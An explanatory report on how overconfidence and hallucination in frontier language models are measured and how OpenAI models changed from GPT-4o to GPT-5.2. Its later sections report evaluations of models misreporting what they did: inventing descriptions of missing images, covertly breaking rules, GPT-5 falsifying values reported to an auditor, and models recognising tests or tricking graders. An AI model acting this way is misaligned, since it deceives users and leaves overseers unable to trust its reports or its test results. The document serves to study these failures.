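# Overconfidence in Frontier Language Models, 2024 to 2026: How It Changed from One Generation to the Next

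## What counts as overconfidence and how it is measured

A language model is overconfident when it answers with more certainty, or states a higher probability of being right, than its accuracy justifies. Language models learn from a very large body of text to continue a passage with likely words, so they produce a plausible name or date just as fluently when they have not learned the right one. Researchers call this a hallucination. A reader who cannot check the answer can judge it by little except whether the model answered at all and how sure it claimed to be.

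Since 2024, developers of the strongest models have repeatedly said that their new releases make things up less often and admit ignorance more often. Whether that is true of a given model depends a good deal on the metric, so this section begins with the metrics.

### Answering when it should decline

A model can show overconfidence by answering a question it should have declined or by assigning too high a probability to its answer. It can do the first without the second, for example by answering every question but labeling its guesses as only 20% likely to be correct.

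Declining to answer, or saying "I don't know", is abstention. To measure it, a tester puts N questions to a model closed-book, which means without web search or documents, and counts c right answers, w wrong ones, p partly right ones and d declined. Four measures follow:

- Accuracy = c / N
- Wrong-answer share = w / N
- AA hallucination rate = w / (w + p + d)
- Net score = 100 × (c − w) / N

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) gives the formulas for a knowledge test from Artificial Analysis (the "AA"), a company that runs its own tests of language models and publishes the results. The test's net score, originally called the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100 and deducts no points for abstaining.

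Take two models and 100 questions, with no partly right answers.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 59 |
| Wrong | 49 | 37 |
| Declined | 11 | 4 |
| Accuracy | 40% | 59% |
| Wrong-answer share | 49% | 37% |
| AA hallucination rate | 49/60 = 82% | 37/41 = 90% |
| Net score | −9 | +22 |

Model B has a higher AA hallucination rate than Model A because it abstains less readily when it lacks the answer. It declined only 4 of the 41 questions it didn't get right, while Model A declined 11 of 60. But across all 100 questions, Model B gave 37 false answers and Model A gave 49. The rate ranks the models differently from the total because it divides false answers by only the questions a model didn't get right. A model that learns more facts has fewer such questions, so its rate can rise even as it gives fewer false answers.

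The wrong-answer share is the figure closest to what a user experiences. It equals accuracy minus net score, because c/N − (c − w)/N = w/N, where c is the number of correct answers, w the number of wrong answers and N the total number of questions. This gives 40 − (−9) = 49 percent for Model A and 59 − 22 = 37 percent for Model B. The formula still holds when some answers are partly right, because those count only in N. Published figures are usually rounded to whole numbers, so the result can be off by a percentage point.

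Real models produce this kind of disagreement too. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with its predecessor, Claude Fable 5. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, the AA hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%, and the net score stayed level. Multiplying each model's hallucination rate by its share of questions not answered correctly shows that Fable 5 answered about 22.0% of all questions wrongly and Fable 5.1 about 23.8%. So the newer model gave roughly two more right answers and two more wrong ones per hundred questions, a much smaller change than the nine-point rise in the hallucination rate suggests.

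*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' current results board, describes the hallucination rate as how often a model answers incorrectly when it should have refused or admitted ignorance. But a wrong answer does not show that the model should have declined. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right on each of 100 questions and estimates that chance correctly. If it answers them all, it gets about 40 wrong and has a net score of about +20, compared with 0 for declining everything. Its AA hallucination rate is 100%, even though it is not overconfident. The rate is a fair measure of how readily a model abstains, but a poor measure of whether abstaining would have been the better choice.

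Whether it is better to answer or abstain depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Under the net score, a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns. If the chance of being right is q, answering earns q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 on average, so it is worthwhile whenever q exceeds one half. With a penalty of k points, the break-even chance becomes k / (1 + k). Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, considered a penalty of 9, under which a model scores above zero only if more than 90% of its attempted answers are right. None of the models they tested did. Jackson and colleagues suggest lowering the penalty to half a point in some future version, which would make guessing worthwhile whenever the chance of being right exceeds one third. Model B beats Model A at every penalty because it has more right answers and fewer wrong ones,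 but many real pairs of models are harder to rank.

The instructions in AA-Omniscience tell the model to give just the answer and that admitting it does not know is better than answering wrong, but they do not specify how much better. A model that declined whenever its chance of being right fell below 80% would be following them reasonably well and would still lose net score. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models in the first round of tests. The model that declined most often still attempted 42% of the questions.

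The four measures above assume one short answer per question. For longer answers, testers use the incorrect-claim rate, which is the share of factual claims that a grader judges false. Because this rate is calculated per claim, a model can lower it by padding an answer with claims that are unlikely to be false, and it can't be compared with the other four measures.

### Stating too high a probability

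Some tests ask outright for a number, as Humanity's Last Exam does when it has the model attach a confidence between 0% and 100% to each answer. That number is the model's stated confidence. The tester sorts the answers into groups with similar stated confidence and compares, within each group, the average confidence with the share that turned out right. In its root-mean-square form the calibration error is

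Calibration error = √( Σ (n / N) × (confidence − accuracy)² )

where the sum runs over the groups and n is the number of answers in a group. Squaring gives a single large gap more weight than several small ones. It also throws away the sign, so a model that understates its chances can end up with the same error as one that overstates them. To call the error overconfidence one has to check that the average confidence lies above the accuracy.

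The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

with the outcome 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better.

An example shows why one might want both calibration error and the Brier score. A model gives 100 answers, stating 90% confidence for 60 of them and 50% for the other 40. It gets 45 of the first group right (75%) and 12 of the second (30%). The gaps are 15 and 20 points, the calibration error is 17 points, and the Brier score is 0.226. A second model also gets 57 answers right but states 57% every time. Its calibration error is zero, but its Brier score is worse, at 0.245, because a constant 57% doesn't help a user tell right answers from wrong ones.

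The Brier score also has a drawback for comparing generations, because it tends to fall as accuracy rises even if the model's assessment of its own answers has not improved. A model that assigns 99% confidence to every answer gets a Brier score of about 0.39 when 60% of its answers are right and about 0.10 when 90% are. It is overconfident in both cases, though less so in the second.

Researchers can also measure a model's confidence without asking the model to state it. Wei and colleagues asked a model the same question 100 times and took the frequency of its most common answer as a sign of how sure it was. For o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, that frequency roughly matched its accuracy. But every model they tested, including o1-preview, stated confidence well above its accuracy. At least for o1-preview, then, answer frequency was a better guide to accuracy than stated confidence.

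### Three recurring tests

Wei and colleagues at OpenAI built the SimpleQA test in 2024. It has 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer that should not change over time, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. Human annotators wrote the questions and kept only those for which at least one of four answers from OpenAI's own models was wrong. Other annotators then answered the questions independently, and the researchers dropped any question on which the two annotators' answers disagreed. They estimated that about 3% of the remaining questions were still faulty. A language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

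The first results show that a summary score can obscure how often a model answers wrongly. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 38.2% of questions right, got 60.8% wrong and declined 1.0%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right, got 36.1% wrong and declined 35.0%. GPT-4o leads by 38.4 to 35.0 on the F-score, which averages accuracy over all questions with accuracy over attempted ones. A net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, would reverse the order, with −22.6 for GPT-4o and −7.2 for Claude.

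Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) judged the SimpleQA question set much less favourably than its makers had. In *SimpleQA Verified*, they report wrong reference answers, skewed topics and many near-duplicates, including 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. They cut the set to 1,000 questions. Correcting it made it easier, so they also removed questions that leading models all answered correctly. The F-score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 55.1 on the original to 58.4 during the cleaning, then fell to 55.6 on the final version, so the model scored nearly the same on two tests of rather different difficulty.

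Even a clean version of SimpleQA does not measure performance on long answers, as Wei and colleagues point out. Its questions have also been public since 2024, and most are based on Wikipedia pages, so a newer model may do better simply because its training data contained more of the answers.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a harder, mostly private benchmark of the same name in November 2025. The original version had 6,000 questions, of which the company published 600. They covered 42 topics in six fields: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. The questions are meant to require expert knowledge, but a program running on OpenAI's GPT-5 generated them from authoritative sources, filtered out ambiguous ones and revised the rest. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the wording may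 therefore favor GPT-5 and related models. They also tested candidate questions on models from many developers to keep the set difficult. Because the questions were selected for difficulty, a 40% share of wrong answers does not estimate how often a model errs in ordinary use.

The test is entirely in English, and many of its sources are from the United States and Britain. It can show that a model answered when declining would have been better, but it can't show how confident the model was in that answer, because the test doesn't require models to give a probability.

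Graders also have to decide what counts as declining to answer, and the rules differ between the two tests. In SimpleQA, a reply that contradicts the reference answer is incorrect even if the model hedges. AA-Omniscience's grading instructions give the example of a reply that professes ignorance and then offers two names, one of them right, and classify it as not attempted. Under SimpleQA's rules, that reply would probably be incorrect. Haas and colleagues graded the same SimpleQA replies ten times and found that the automatic grader was inconsistent on soft refusals and hedges, among other cases. A developer who trains a model to hedge more might therefore change its measured abstention rate considerably without changing which facts it gets right.

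Vectara's leaderboard measures a different fault, unfaithfulness to a source document. Vectara, which sells document-search software, gives each model a document and asks for a summary based only on that document. A classifier, itself a language model, then checks whether the summary contains anything the document does not support. Faithfulness matters to people who use models to digest reports, but a summary that repeats a falsehood in the document passes, and a model with very little knowledge can do well by staying close to the original wording. A good score is therefore not evidence that a model recognises the gaps in its own knowledge or guesses less in closed-book use.

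### Why figures from different dates do not join up

Several things other than the models changed between late 2025 and late 2026, so a difference in AA-Omniscience scores between models from those two periods is not necessarily progress.

Jackson and colleagues graded AA-Omniscience answers with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, after finding that it agreed with human graders better than three alternatives did. Artificial Analysis replaced it with Gemini 3 Flash in the first half of 2026, and in August it switched to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The company said the effect was small, with most models moving by less than a point on its Intelligence Index. But AA-Omniscience then made up only 12% of that index, so a shift of a few points on AA-Omniscience would barely have changed it.

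Such a shift may have happened. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave its AA-Omniscience score as 40. The accuracy and hallucination rate that the company quoted for the same model in September work out to 43. Chance probably doesn't explain the difference, since Jackson and colleagues found that repeated runs of a model hardly differ. The new grader seems the most likely cause, but the company has not published the grader's effect on AA-Omniscience separately, and some other change to the run could have contributed.

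In October 2026 Artificial Analysis also changed the questions, cutting the set to 3,000 for version 1.1. It removed questions that had become too easy to distinguish between models, dropped the 600 published ones, repaired faulty or ambiguous items and added new ones. The company warns that scores are not directly comparable with the first version, and that most models score lower on v1.1 without having got worse. Claude Fable 5.1's score, however, rose from about 43 in the September figures to 46, so no fixed correction can convert old scores into new ones. Comparisons across generations are sound only between models tested on the same version with the same grader.

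Most current models can reason at length before they answer, and their scores also depend on how much reasoning effort the user or tester allows. Artificial Analysis lists each effort setting separately and found that Fable 5.1 scored from 58 to 66 on the Intelligence Index across five settings. The effect on recall may be smaller. On the v1.1 board, the model's accuracy is 68% at the highest setting and 67% at the next one down. Still, comparing a new model at full effort with an old one at low effort does not show how much changed between generations.

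Scores for some recent Claude models may include answers from another model. Anthropic's safety filters can pass a flagged question from Fable 5 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis recorded this fallback on 9% of AA-Omniscience questions, so the published score combines both models' answers. The fallback cannot have changed Fable 5's accuracy by more than nine points, and the real effect is probably much smaller, since Opus 4.8 will have got some of those questions right and Fable 5 would have missed some. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the testing firm Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one that included the fallback answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Counting refusals as failures would be especially problematic on a test of overconfidence, because a grader that sees only the refusal may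 well wrongly record a safety refusal as an admission of ignorance.

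## OpenAI from GPT-4o to GPT-5

In late 2024 OpenAI offered two kinds of model. GPT-4o answered immediately, while o1 and its relatives wrote out a long chain of reasoning first. GPT-5, released in August 2025, included a fast model, gpt-5-main, that replaced GPT-4o, and a reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, that replaced o3, the successor to o1. Most of OpenAI's claims about GPT-5's honesty compare one of these pairs. The choice of pair matters because o3 guessed more than o1 had, which made it easier to improve on.

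### Guessing in o1, o3 and o4-mini

In the system card for o1, OpenAI (2024) reported results for SimpleQA and for PersonQA, a set of questions about people with answers taken from public facts. The card for o3 and the smaller o4-mini, released the following April, used the same two tests (OpenAI, 2025). For each test, OpenAI reported accuracy and a "hallucination rate". GPT-4o's SimpleQA figures match those of Wei and colleagues, which shows that the rate on that test is the share of wrong answers. The rate seems to mean the same on PersonQA, but that test is internal, and the blogger Willison (2025) could find no further details of it.

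The table gives percentages of all questions. The declined share is 100% minus the shares answered right and wrong, so it can be off by a point because of rounding.

| Model (date of card) | SimpleQA right | wrong | declined | PersonQA right | wrong | declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (Dec 2024) | 38 | 61 | 1 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| o1 (Dec 2024) | 47 | 44 | 9 | 55 | 20 | 25 |
| o1 (Apr 2025) | 47 | 44 | 9 | 47 | 16 | 37 |
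| o3 (Apr 2025) | 49 | 51 | 0 | 59 | 33 | 8 |
| GPT-4o-mini (Dec 2024) | 9 | 90 | 1 | 28 | 52 | 20 |
| o1-mini (Dec 2024) | 7 | 60 | 33 | 20 | 27 | 53 |
| o4-mini (Apr 2025) | 20 | 79 | 1 | 36 | 48 | 16 |

o1 was a clear improvement on GPT-4o. Per hundred SimpleQA questions it gave nine more right answers and seventeen fewer wrong ones. In OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* the company had already noticed that o1-preview and o1-mini declined more often than the models without reasoning, and suggested that they might use their reasoning to recognise when they did not know an answer.

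That can't be the whole explanation, because o3 and o4-mini also reason before they answer, and they declined almost nothing on SimpleQA. Compared with o1, o3 attempted about nine more SimpleQA questions in every hundred, and got two more right and seven more wrong. On PersonQA it attempted 29 more in every hundred, and got twelve more right and seventeen more wrong. Its net score, right answers minus wrong ones, was therefore lower than o1's on both tests, at −2 against +3 on SimpleQA and +26 against +31 on PersonQA. Of the PersonQA questions it didn't get right, o1 gave a wrong answer to 30% and declined the rest, while o3 gave a wrong answer to 80%.

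OpenAI wrote that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", both accurate and inaccurate. The company called the effect minor on SimpleQA and said it did not yet understand the cause.

The rise from 16% to 33% on PersonQA made headlines, including Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors*. Willison doubted that the result deserved so many headlines, and there is some reason to doubt the size of the jump, because o1's own share of wrong answers on PersonQA changed from 20% to 16% between the two cards. OpenAI's only explanation is a general note that it tests the latest version of each live model. Measured from 20%, the share of wrong answers rose by about two thirds instead of doubling. But o3 guessed more than o1 on both tests, whichever o1 figure is used. o4-mini also guessed more than o1 and more than o1-mini, the earlier small reasoning model. It got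 20% of SimpleQA questions right, compared with 7% for o1-mini, but it declined to answer only 1%, compared with a third for o1-mini.

### GPT-5 with web search

OpenAI claimed in its launch post, *Introducing GPT-5*, that with web search on, GPT-5's answers were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error, and that with reasoning, they were about 80% less likely than o3's to contain one.

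OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the test behind these numbers. OpenAI gave each model prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and let it search the web. A grading model, also with web access, then extracted the factual claims from each answer and checked them for major and minor errors. The results appear in the card's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*.

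| Model | Incorrect-claim rate | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |

The launch claims evidently come from the middle column, where gpt-5-main had 44% fewer answers with a major error than GPT-4o, and gpt-5-thinking had 78% fewer than o3. OpenAI left the "major" qualification out of the launch post. The other two columns imply that gpt-5-thinking made about 0.34 false claims per answer. Unless those claims were concentrated in a few very bad answers, many answers without a major error still contained a minor one.

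Measured per claim, gpt-5-main's reduction in false claims relative to GPT-4o is smaller, at 26%. It also made fewer claims, about 6.5 per answer compared with 7.8. False claims fell from about 1.0 per answer to 0.6, and more than a third of that drop came from making fewer claims. The number of claims matters much less for gpt-5-thinking, which made nearly as many correct claims as o3 while cutting false ones from about 1.1 per answer to 0.3.

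The grader is another source of doubt. People who independently judged the claims it had extracted agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI examined the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. Even so, a 25% disagreement rate is large compared with the 3.3-point gap between gpt-5-main and GPT-4o. Random grading mistakes would mostly obscure the difference between the models, but a grader that was systematically more lenient toward one model's writing style could produce a gap of that size by itself. Such a bias is less likely to explain the eight-point gap between gpt-5-thinking and o3.

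OpenAI found a similar gap on three public sets of prompts that call for long factual answers. In its *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, 0.7% to 1.0% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were incorrect, depending on the set, compared with 4.5% to 5.7% of o3's.

Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the ChatGPT test, because the conversations are private. The nearest outside evidence is Vectara's test of whether models summarise articles faithfully, which is relevant to web search because a model that finds the right page must still report it correctly. According to TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did*, the hallucination rates on Vectara's original set were 1.4% for GPT-5, 1.49% for GPT-4o and 1.8% for the older GPT-4. The set had 1,000 articles, so the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-4o is about one summary.

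By then the test no longer separated good models well. In late 2025 Vectara replaced the set with more than 7,700 articles, many of them longer and more technical. GPT-5 and several other reasoning models had rates above 10% on the new set, while Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had 3.3%. These results don't contradict OpenAI's figures, which come from a different task. The claims about answers with web search remain untested.

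### GPT-5 without web search

Many programs call OpenAI's models without search, and OpenAI said it had also worked on reducing false statements in that setting. The evidence is in the card's SimpleQA results and a chart, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, which covers the three sets of prompts for long answers. The LongFact prompts, written by a language model, are requests for detail about broad concepts or specific objects such as people and places. The FActScore prompts are requests for biographies. For all three sets, OpenAI had o3 list the claims in each answer and check them on the web in batches of ten.

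| Model | SimpleQA right | wrong | declined | False claims: LongFact-Concepts | LongFact-Objects | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 5.9% | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 7% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 5.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 0.9% | 1.8% | 3.7% |
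| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 2.3% | 9.6% | 37.7% |

In long answers, gpt-5-thinking made false claims at less than a fifth of o3's rate on all three sets. o3 was also the grader, but that probably doesn't explain the gap, because any leniency toward its own answers would have narrowed it.

GPT-4o, however, was already about as good as GPT-5. gpt-5-main did slightly worse than GPT-4o on two of the three sets. gpt-5-thinking also did slightly worse on two, though it made noticeably fewer errors in biographies. Much of the large improvement that OpenAI advertised was therefore a recovery from o3. The same applies to the eightfold fall in false statements that OpenAI reported on difficult health conversations, which was also measured against o3.

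On SimpleQA, the gains are small for the two larger models. Compared with o3, gpt-5-thinking gave one more right answer and six fewer wrong ones per hundred questions, which OpenAI called a slight improvement. In its own card four months earlier, o3 had scored 49% right and 51% wrong, so the figures published under the same model name had shifted by five points. GPT-4o's figures had shifted by more since December.

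gpt-5-main's lead over GPT-4o did not last. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* the company compared two versions of GPT-5 on SimpleQA. The August version got 46% right and 49% wrong, close enough to gpt-5-main's figures that it is very probably the same model. The October version got 44% right and 52% wrong, exactly what GPT-4o had scored in the August card.

In an outside test called AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues ranked GPT-5 second for accuracy in November 2025, behind xAI's Grok 4. But only three of the models gave more right answers than wrong ones, and GPT-5 was not one of them, because it tended to guess instead of abstaining. They reported that the AA hallucination rate of Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku was less than a third of GPT-5's at high reasoning effort. They gave Haiku's rate as 26% in one place and 28% in another, which puts GPT-5's above 78% or above 84%.

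A third party's copy of Artificial Analysis's records lists GPT-5 (high) with about 39% accuracy and an AA hallucination rate of 81%, which would mean wrong answers to about 49% of all questions. The launch announcement does not confirm either number, but OpenAI's own results show a similar pattern. Of the SimpleQA questions that gpt-5-thinking did not get right, it gave a wrong answer to 89% rather than declining to answer. This is good evidence that GPT-5 still guessed heavily, but without a comparable result for o3, AA-Omniscience can't show whether GPT-5 guessed less than o3.

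The best outside evidence of progress concerns citations. *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do*, a *Nature* news report reprinted by Human Progress, describes a test by Asai, a researcher whose institute built a rival system for reviewing scientific literature. Without internet access, GPT-5 invented or garbled half as many citations as GPT-4o, but it still got 39% of them wrong.

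The evidence therefore only partly confirms the claim that GPT-5 produces fewer falsehoods without search. GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o on citations, but neither outside test shows that it had become much more likely to decline to answer. Testers measure GPT-5's calibration error separately, on Humanity's Last Exam.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

A month after the launch, OpenAI published an explanation of why models guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the full argument in two parts, one for each stage of training.

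In the first stage a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues show that it will produce falsehoods even if that text contains none. Their proof turns the model into a sorter of true statements from false ones, which counts a statement as true if the model gives it a high enough probability. If the sorter makes many mistakes, the model must also generate many errors:

Error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − V/E − δ

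Here V and E are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements the model might plausibly produce, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from those of the training text. Both corrections are usually small for questions with many possible wrong answers. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can tell good spelling from bad and rarely misspells. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at the end of this stage.

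Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases, and the second part of the argument is about why it often doesn't. If a test doesn't penalize wrong answers, any guess that might be right scores better on average than declining to answer. A random guess at a birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point, and over thousands of questions such guesses raise a model's ranking. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used tests gave no credit for abstaining, and that the tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit at best.

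Kalai and colleagues propose putting a confidence target t in the instructions. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. This is the same break-even rule, solved for the penalty, so a target of 0.75 gives a penalty of 3 (the paper has 2, apparently by mistake). Unlike in AA-Omniscience, the model would know the exact penalty for an error before deciding whether to answer. Kalai and colleagues also want the targets added to the mainstream tests that developers compete on. They argue that one more specialised test of hallucination would do little to offset all the others that reward guessing.

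OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post on the paper, compares two small models on SimpleQA. gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of questions, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. o4-mini abstained on 1%, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead, though it gave nearly three times as many false answers. If the two models have roughly the same factual knowledge, the extra 51 questions per hundred that o4-mini answered added two right answers and 49 wrong ones, so gpt-5-thinking-mini declined almost exactly the questions it should have.

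This is the strongest evidence in OpenAI's own figures that a GPT-5 model guessed less than its predecessor. But the example is not typical of GPT-5. The post leaves out the larger model, gpt-5-thinking, which declined only 5% of the same questions and got 40% wrong. Gpt-5-thinking-mini also still guessed, since it was wrong on more than half of the questions it answered.

The scoring argument better explains why models keep guessing than why the rate of guessing rose and fell. Right-or-wrong tests dominated the rankings when o1-mini declined to answer a third of SimpleQA questions, when o4-mini declined 1% and when gpt-5-thinking-mini declined half. A roughly constant incentive can't account for those swings. The explanation may lie in the rewards that developers use in training. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI warns that models may learn to be overconfident, or to trick a fallible grader, because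 successful attempts earn a high reward. If a training reward counts only right answers, a model can earn it by guessing but not by declining to answer. OpenAI does not describe the rewards used for o3 in that model's card, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

### Admitting that a task is impossible

OpenAI also claimed that GPT-5 was more honest about what it could not do. The card calls an answer deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. This is broader than overconfidence, but the two overlap, for example when a model should decline to answer but confidently describes an image it never received.

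OpenAI removed the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, and put the questions to its reasoning models o3 and gpt-5-thinking. o3 gave a deceptive answer 87% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 9%. When OpenAI disabled web tools or made them return errors, the rates were 61% and 11%, respectively. On coding tasks with an obstacle that the model could not remove, the rates were 47% and 17%.

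The launch livestream presented these results poorly. FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025) pointed out that in the deception chart a bar labelled 50.0 was shorter than one labelled 47.4. The 47.4 matches o3's rate on the coding tasks, so the 50.0 probably should have been GPT-5's 17%.

A more serious reason for caution is that OpenAI tested gpt-5-thinking on the same kinds of failure it had trained the model to admit. During training, OpenAI gave the model impossible coding assignments and tasks with missing inputs or broken tools, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. The results show that the training worked on those kinds of failure, but a model can learn to notice a missing image without learning to notice a gap in its knowledge.

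AbstentionBench, a public test by Kirichenko and colleagues, is a better check on whether what GPT-5 learned carried over to other questions. Its questions are underspecified, ill-posed or impossible to answer, and the score is the share that the model declines. The score rose only from 44% for o3 to 53% for gpt-5-thinking, which still answered nearly half of the questions. Outsiders have not tested the specific claims about missing images and broken tools.

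To estimate deception in real use, OpenAI ran a monitor over a large set of conversations representative of ChatGPT traffic. The monitor reads the model's chain of reasoning alongside its answer and flags signs of deception. It flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of those from a near-final gpt-5-thinking. On a labelled internal set, 81% of its flags were correct and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases. The share of correct flags depends on how common deception is, so it may well be lower in ordinary traffic, where deception is rarer.

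A monitor of this kind could also show a fall because the newer model's reasoning reveals less. OpenAI published some evidence against that in an April 2026 addition to the card, which reported that GPT-5's reasoning was on average easier to monitor than o3's. The figures can't be compared with the 0.17% rate in o1's card, because OpenAI measured that rate using synthetic prompts and a rudimentary monitor. In about a quarter of the cases flagged there, o1 had made something up, typically a reference, and its reasoning showed signs that it was aware of doing so. The fall from 4.8% to 2.1% is untested, since checking it would require private conversations and the models' full reasoning.

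The closest outside check is Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, counted GPT-5's covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, in 24 simulated settings before the model's release. The average rate was 5.12% for o3 and 2.46% for GPT-5. This roughly matches the halving that OpenAI saw in its traffic, though the two rates measure different things.

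Apollo's deception rates depended heavily on how it defined deception. After the system card came out, Apollo adopted a stricter definition for one setting, the Impossible Coding Task, and GPT-5's rate there dropped from 57% to 2.1%. If the overall average weights all settings equally, the change took about 2.3 points off GPT-5's overall rate, nearly as much as the 2.46% that remained. It may have lowered o3's rate too, so the ratio between the two models may have changed less. OpenAI's 17% on impossible coding tasks comes from a different test, but a change of definition could shift that number as well.

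GPT-5 was also worse than o3 in one of the settings. Apollo Research gave each model a measuring tool and a channel for reporting to an auditor, where an honest report could lead regulators to shut the organisation down. o3 never reported false values, while GPT-5 did in 3% of runs. When Apollo added an instruction that nothing mattered except the goal, the rates rose to 1% for o3 and 21% for GPT-5. Apollo's results therefore only partly confirm that GPT-5 deceived less than o3, since it did so on average but not in every setting.

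GPT-5 reasoned in 48% of samples about how a grader would score its behaviour, and in 14% it recognised a test of its honesty or ethics. Apollo found no consistent link between that recognition and honest behaviour within individual settings, but could not rule out that GPT-5 behaves better in tests than in ordinary use.

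## OpenAI from GPT-5.1 to GPT-6

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, GPT-5.2 four weeks later and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in between. The company reported that GPT-5.2 made fewer errors than GPT-5.1 in everyday ChatGPT use. But GPT-5.2 and the models that followed it seem to have guessed far more than GPT-5.1 on hard questions without search. Both kinds of result improved with GPT-6 Astra.

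### OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.2

OpenAI claims in *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) that answers with errors were 30% less common from GPT-5.2 Thinking, the reasoning version, than from GPT-5.1 Thinking. OpenAI ran both models on de-identified ChatGPT queries, with search on and maximum reasoning effort, and had other models look for errors. The post's appendix also gives results without search.

| Answers with errors | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Relative fall |
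|---|---|---|---|
| Search on | 8.8% | 6.1% | 31% |
| Search off | 12.7% | 12.0% | 6% |

Nearly all of the gain depended on search. Without it, GPT-5.2 gave only seven fewer faulty answers per thousand. GPT-5.2 had probably become better at finding and using sources, but not much better at identifying questions it couldn't answer correctly.

OpenAI was more modest in the system card it published the same day. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) rates GPT-5.2 Thinking as on par with its predecessors or slightly better. As in August, a grading model with web access checked answers to representative ChatGPT prompts. The results are in charts, for which Aigazine, a news site, gives these values:

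| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect-claim rate | 1.1% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Answers with a major error | 7.3% | 8.8% | 5.8% |

These values are unconfirmed, but the 8.8% for GPT-5.1 matches the launch post. The match suggests that the post's "errors" were major errors only. OpenAI had left out that qualification once before, when it launched GPT-5. Sources give slightly different figures for GPT-5.2, but the differences are too small to matter. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* gives 6.2%.

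GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on both measures, which made GPT-5.2's improvement look larger in OpenAI's launch claim. GPT-5.2 had 34% fewer answers with a major error than GPT-5.1, but only 21% fewer than GPT-5. OpenAI's claims for GPT-5 had also looked stronger because they compared it with a weak predecessor, o3, and that effect was much larger.

GPT-5.1 made errors more often than GPT-5 with search, but may have made them less often without it. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post about the release, repeats Mashable's error rates of 16.8% for GPT-5, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 and 10.9% for GPT-5.2. The 12.7% matches OpenAI's own figure for answers without search, but the comparison also depends on the 16.8% being right.

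### Why GPT-5 has two error rates

In August 2025, OpenAI reported an incorrect-claim rate of 4.5% for GPT-5, four times the 1.1% in the December card. The share of answers with a major error, however, rose from 4.8% to 7.3%.

OpenAI notes that its comparison values come from the latest versions of older models, so GPT-5 itself may have changed. But an improvement in the model would normally have lowered both figures, so OpenAI probably also changed the test or how it counted the results.

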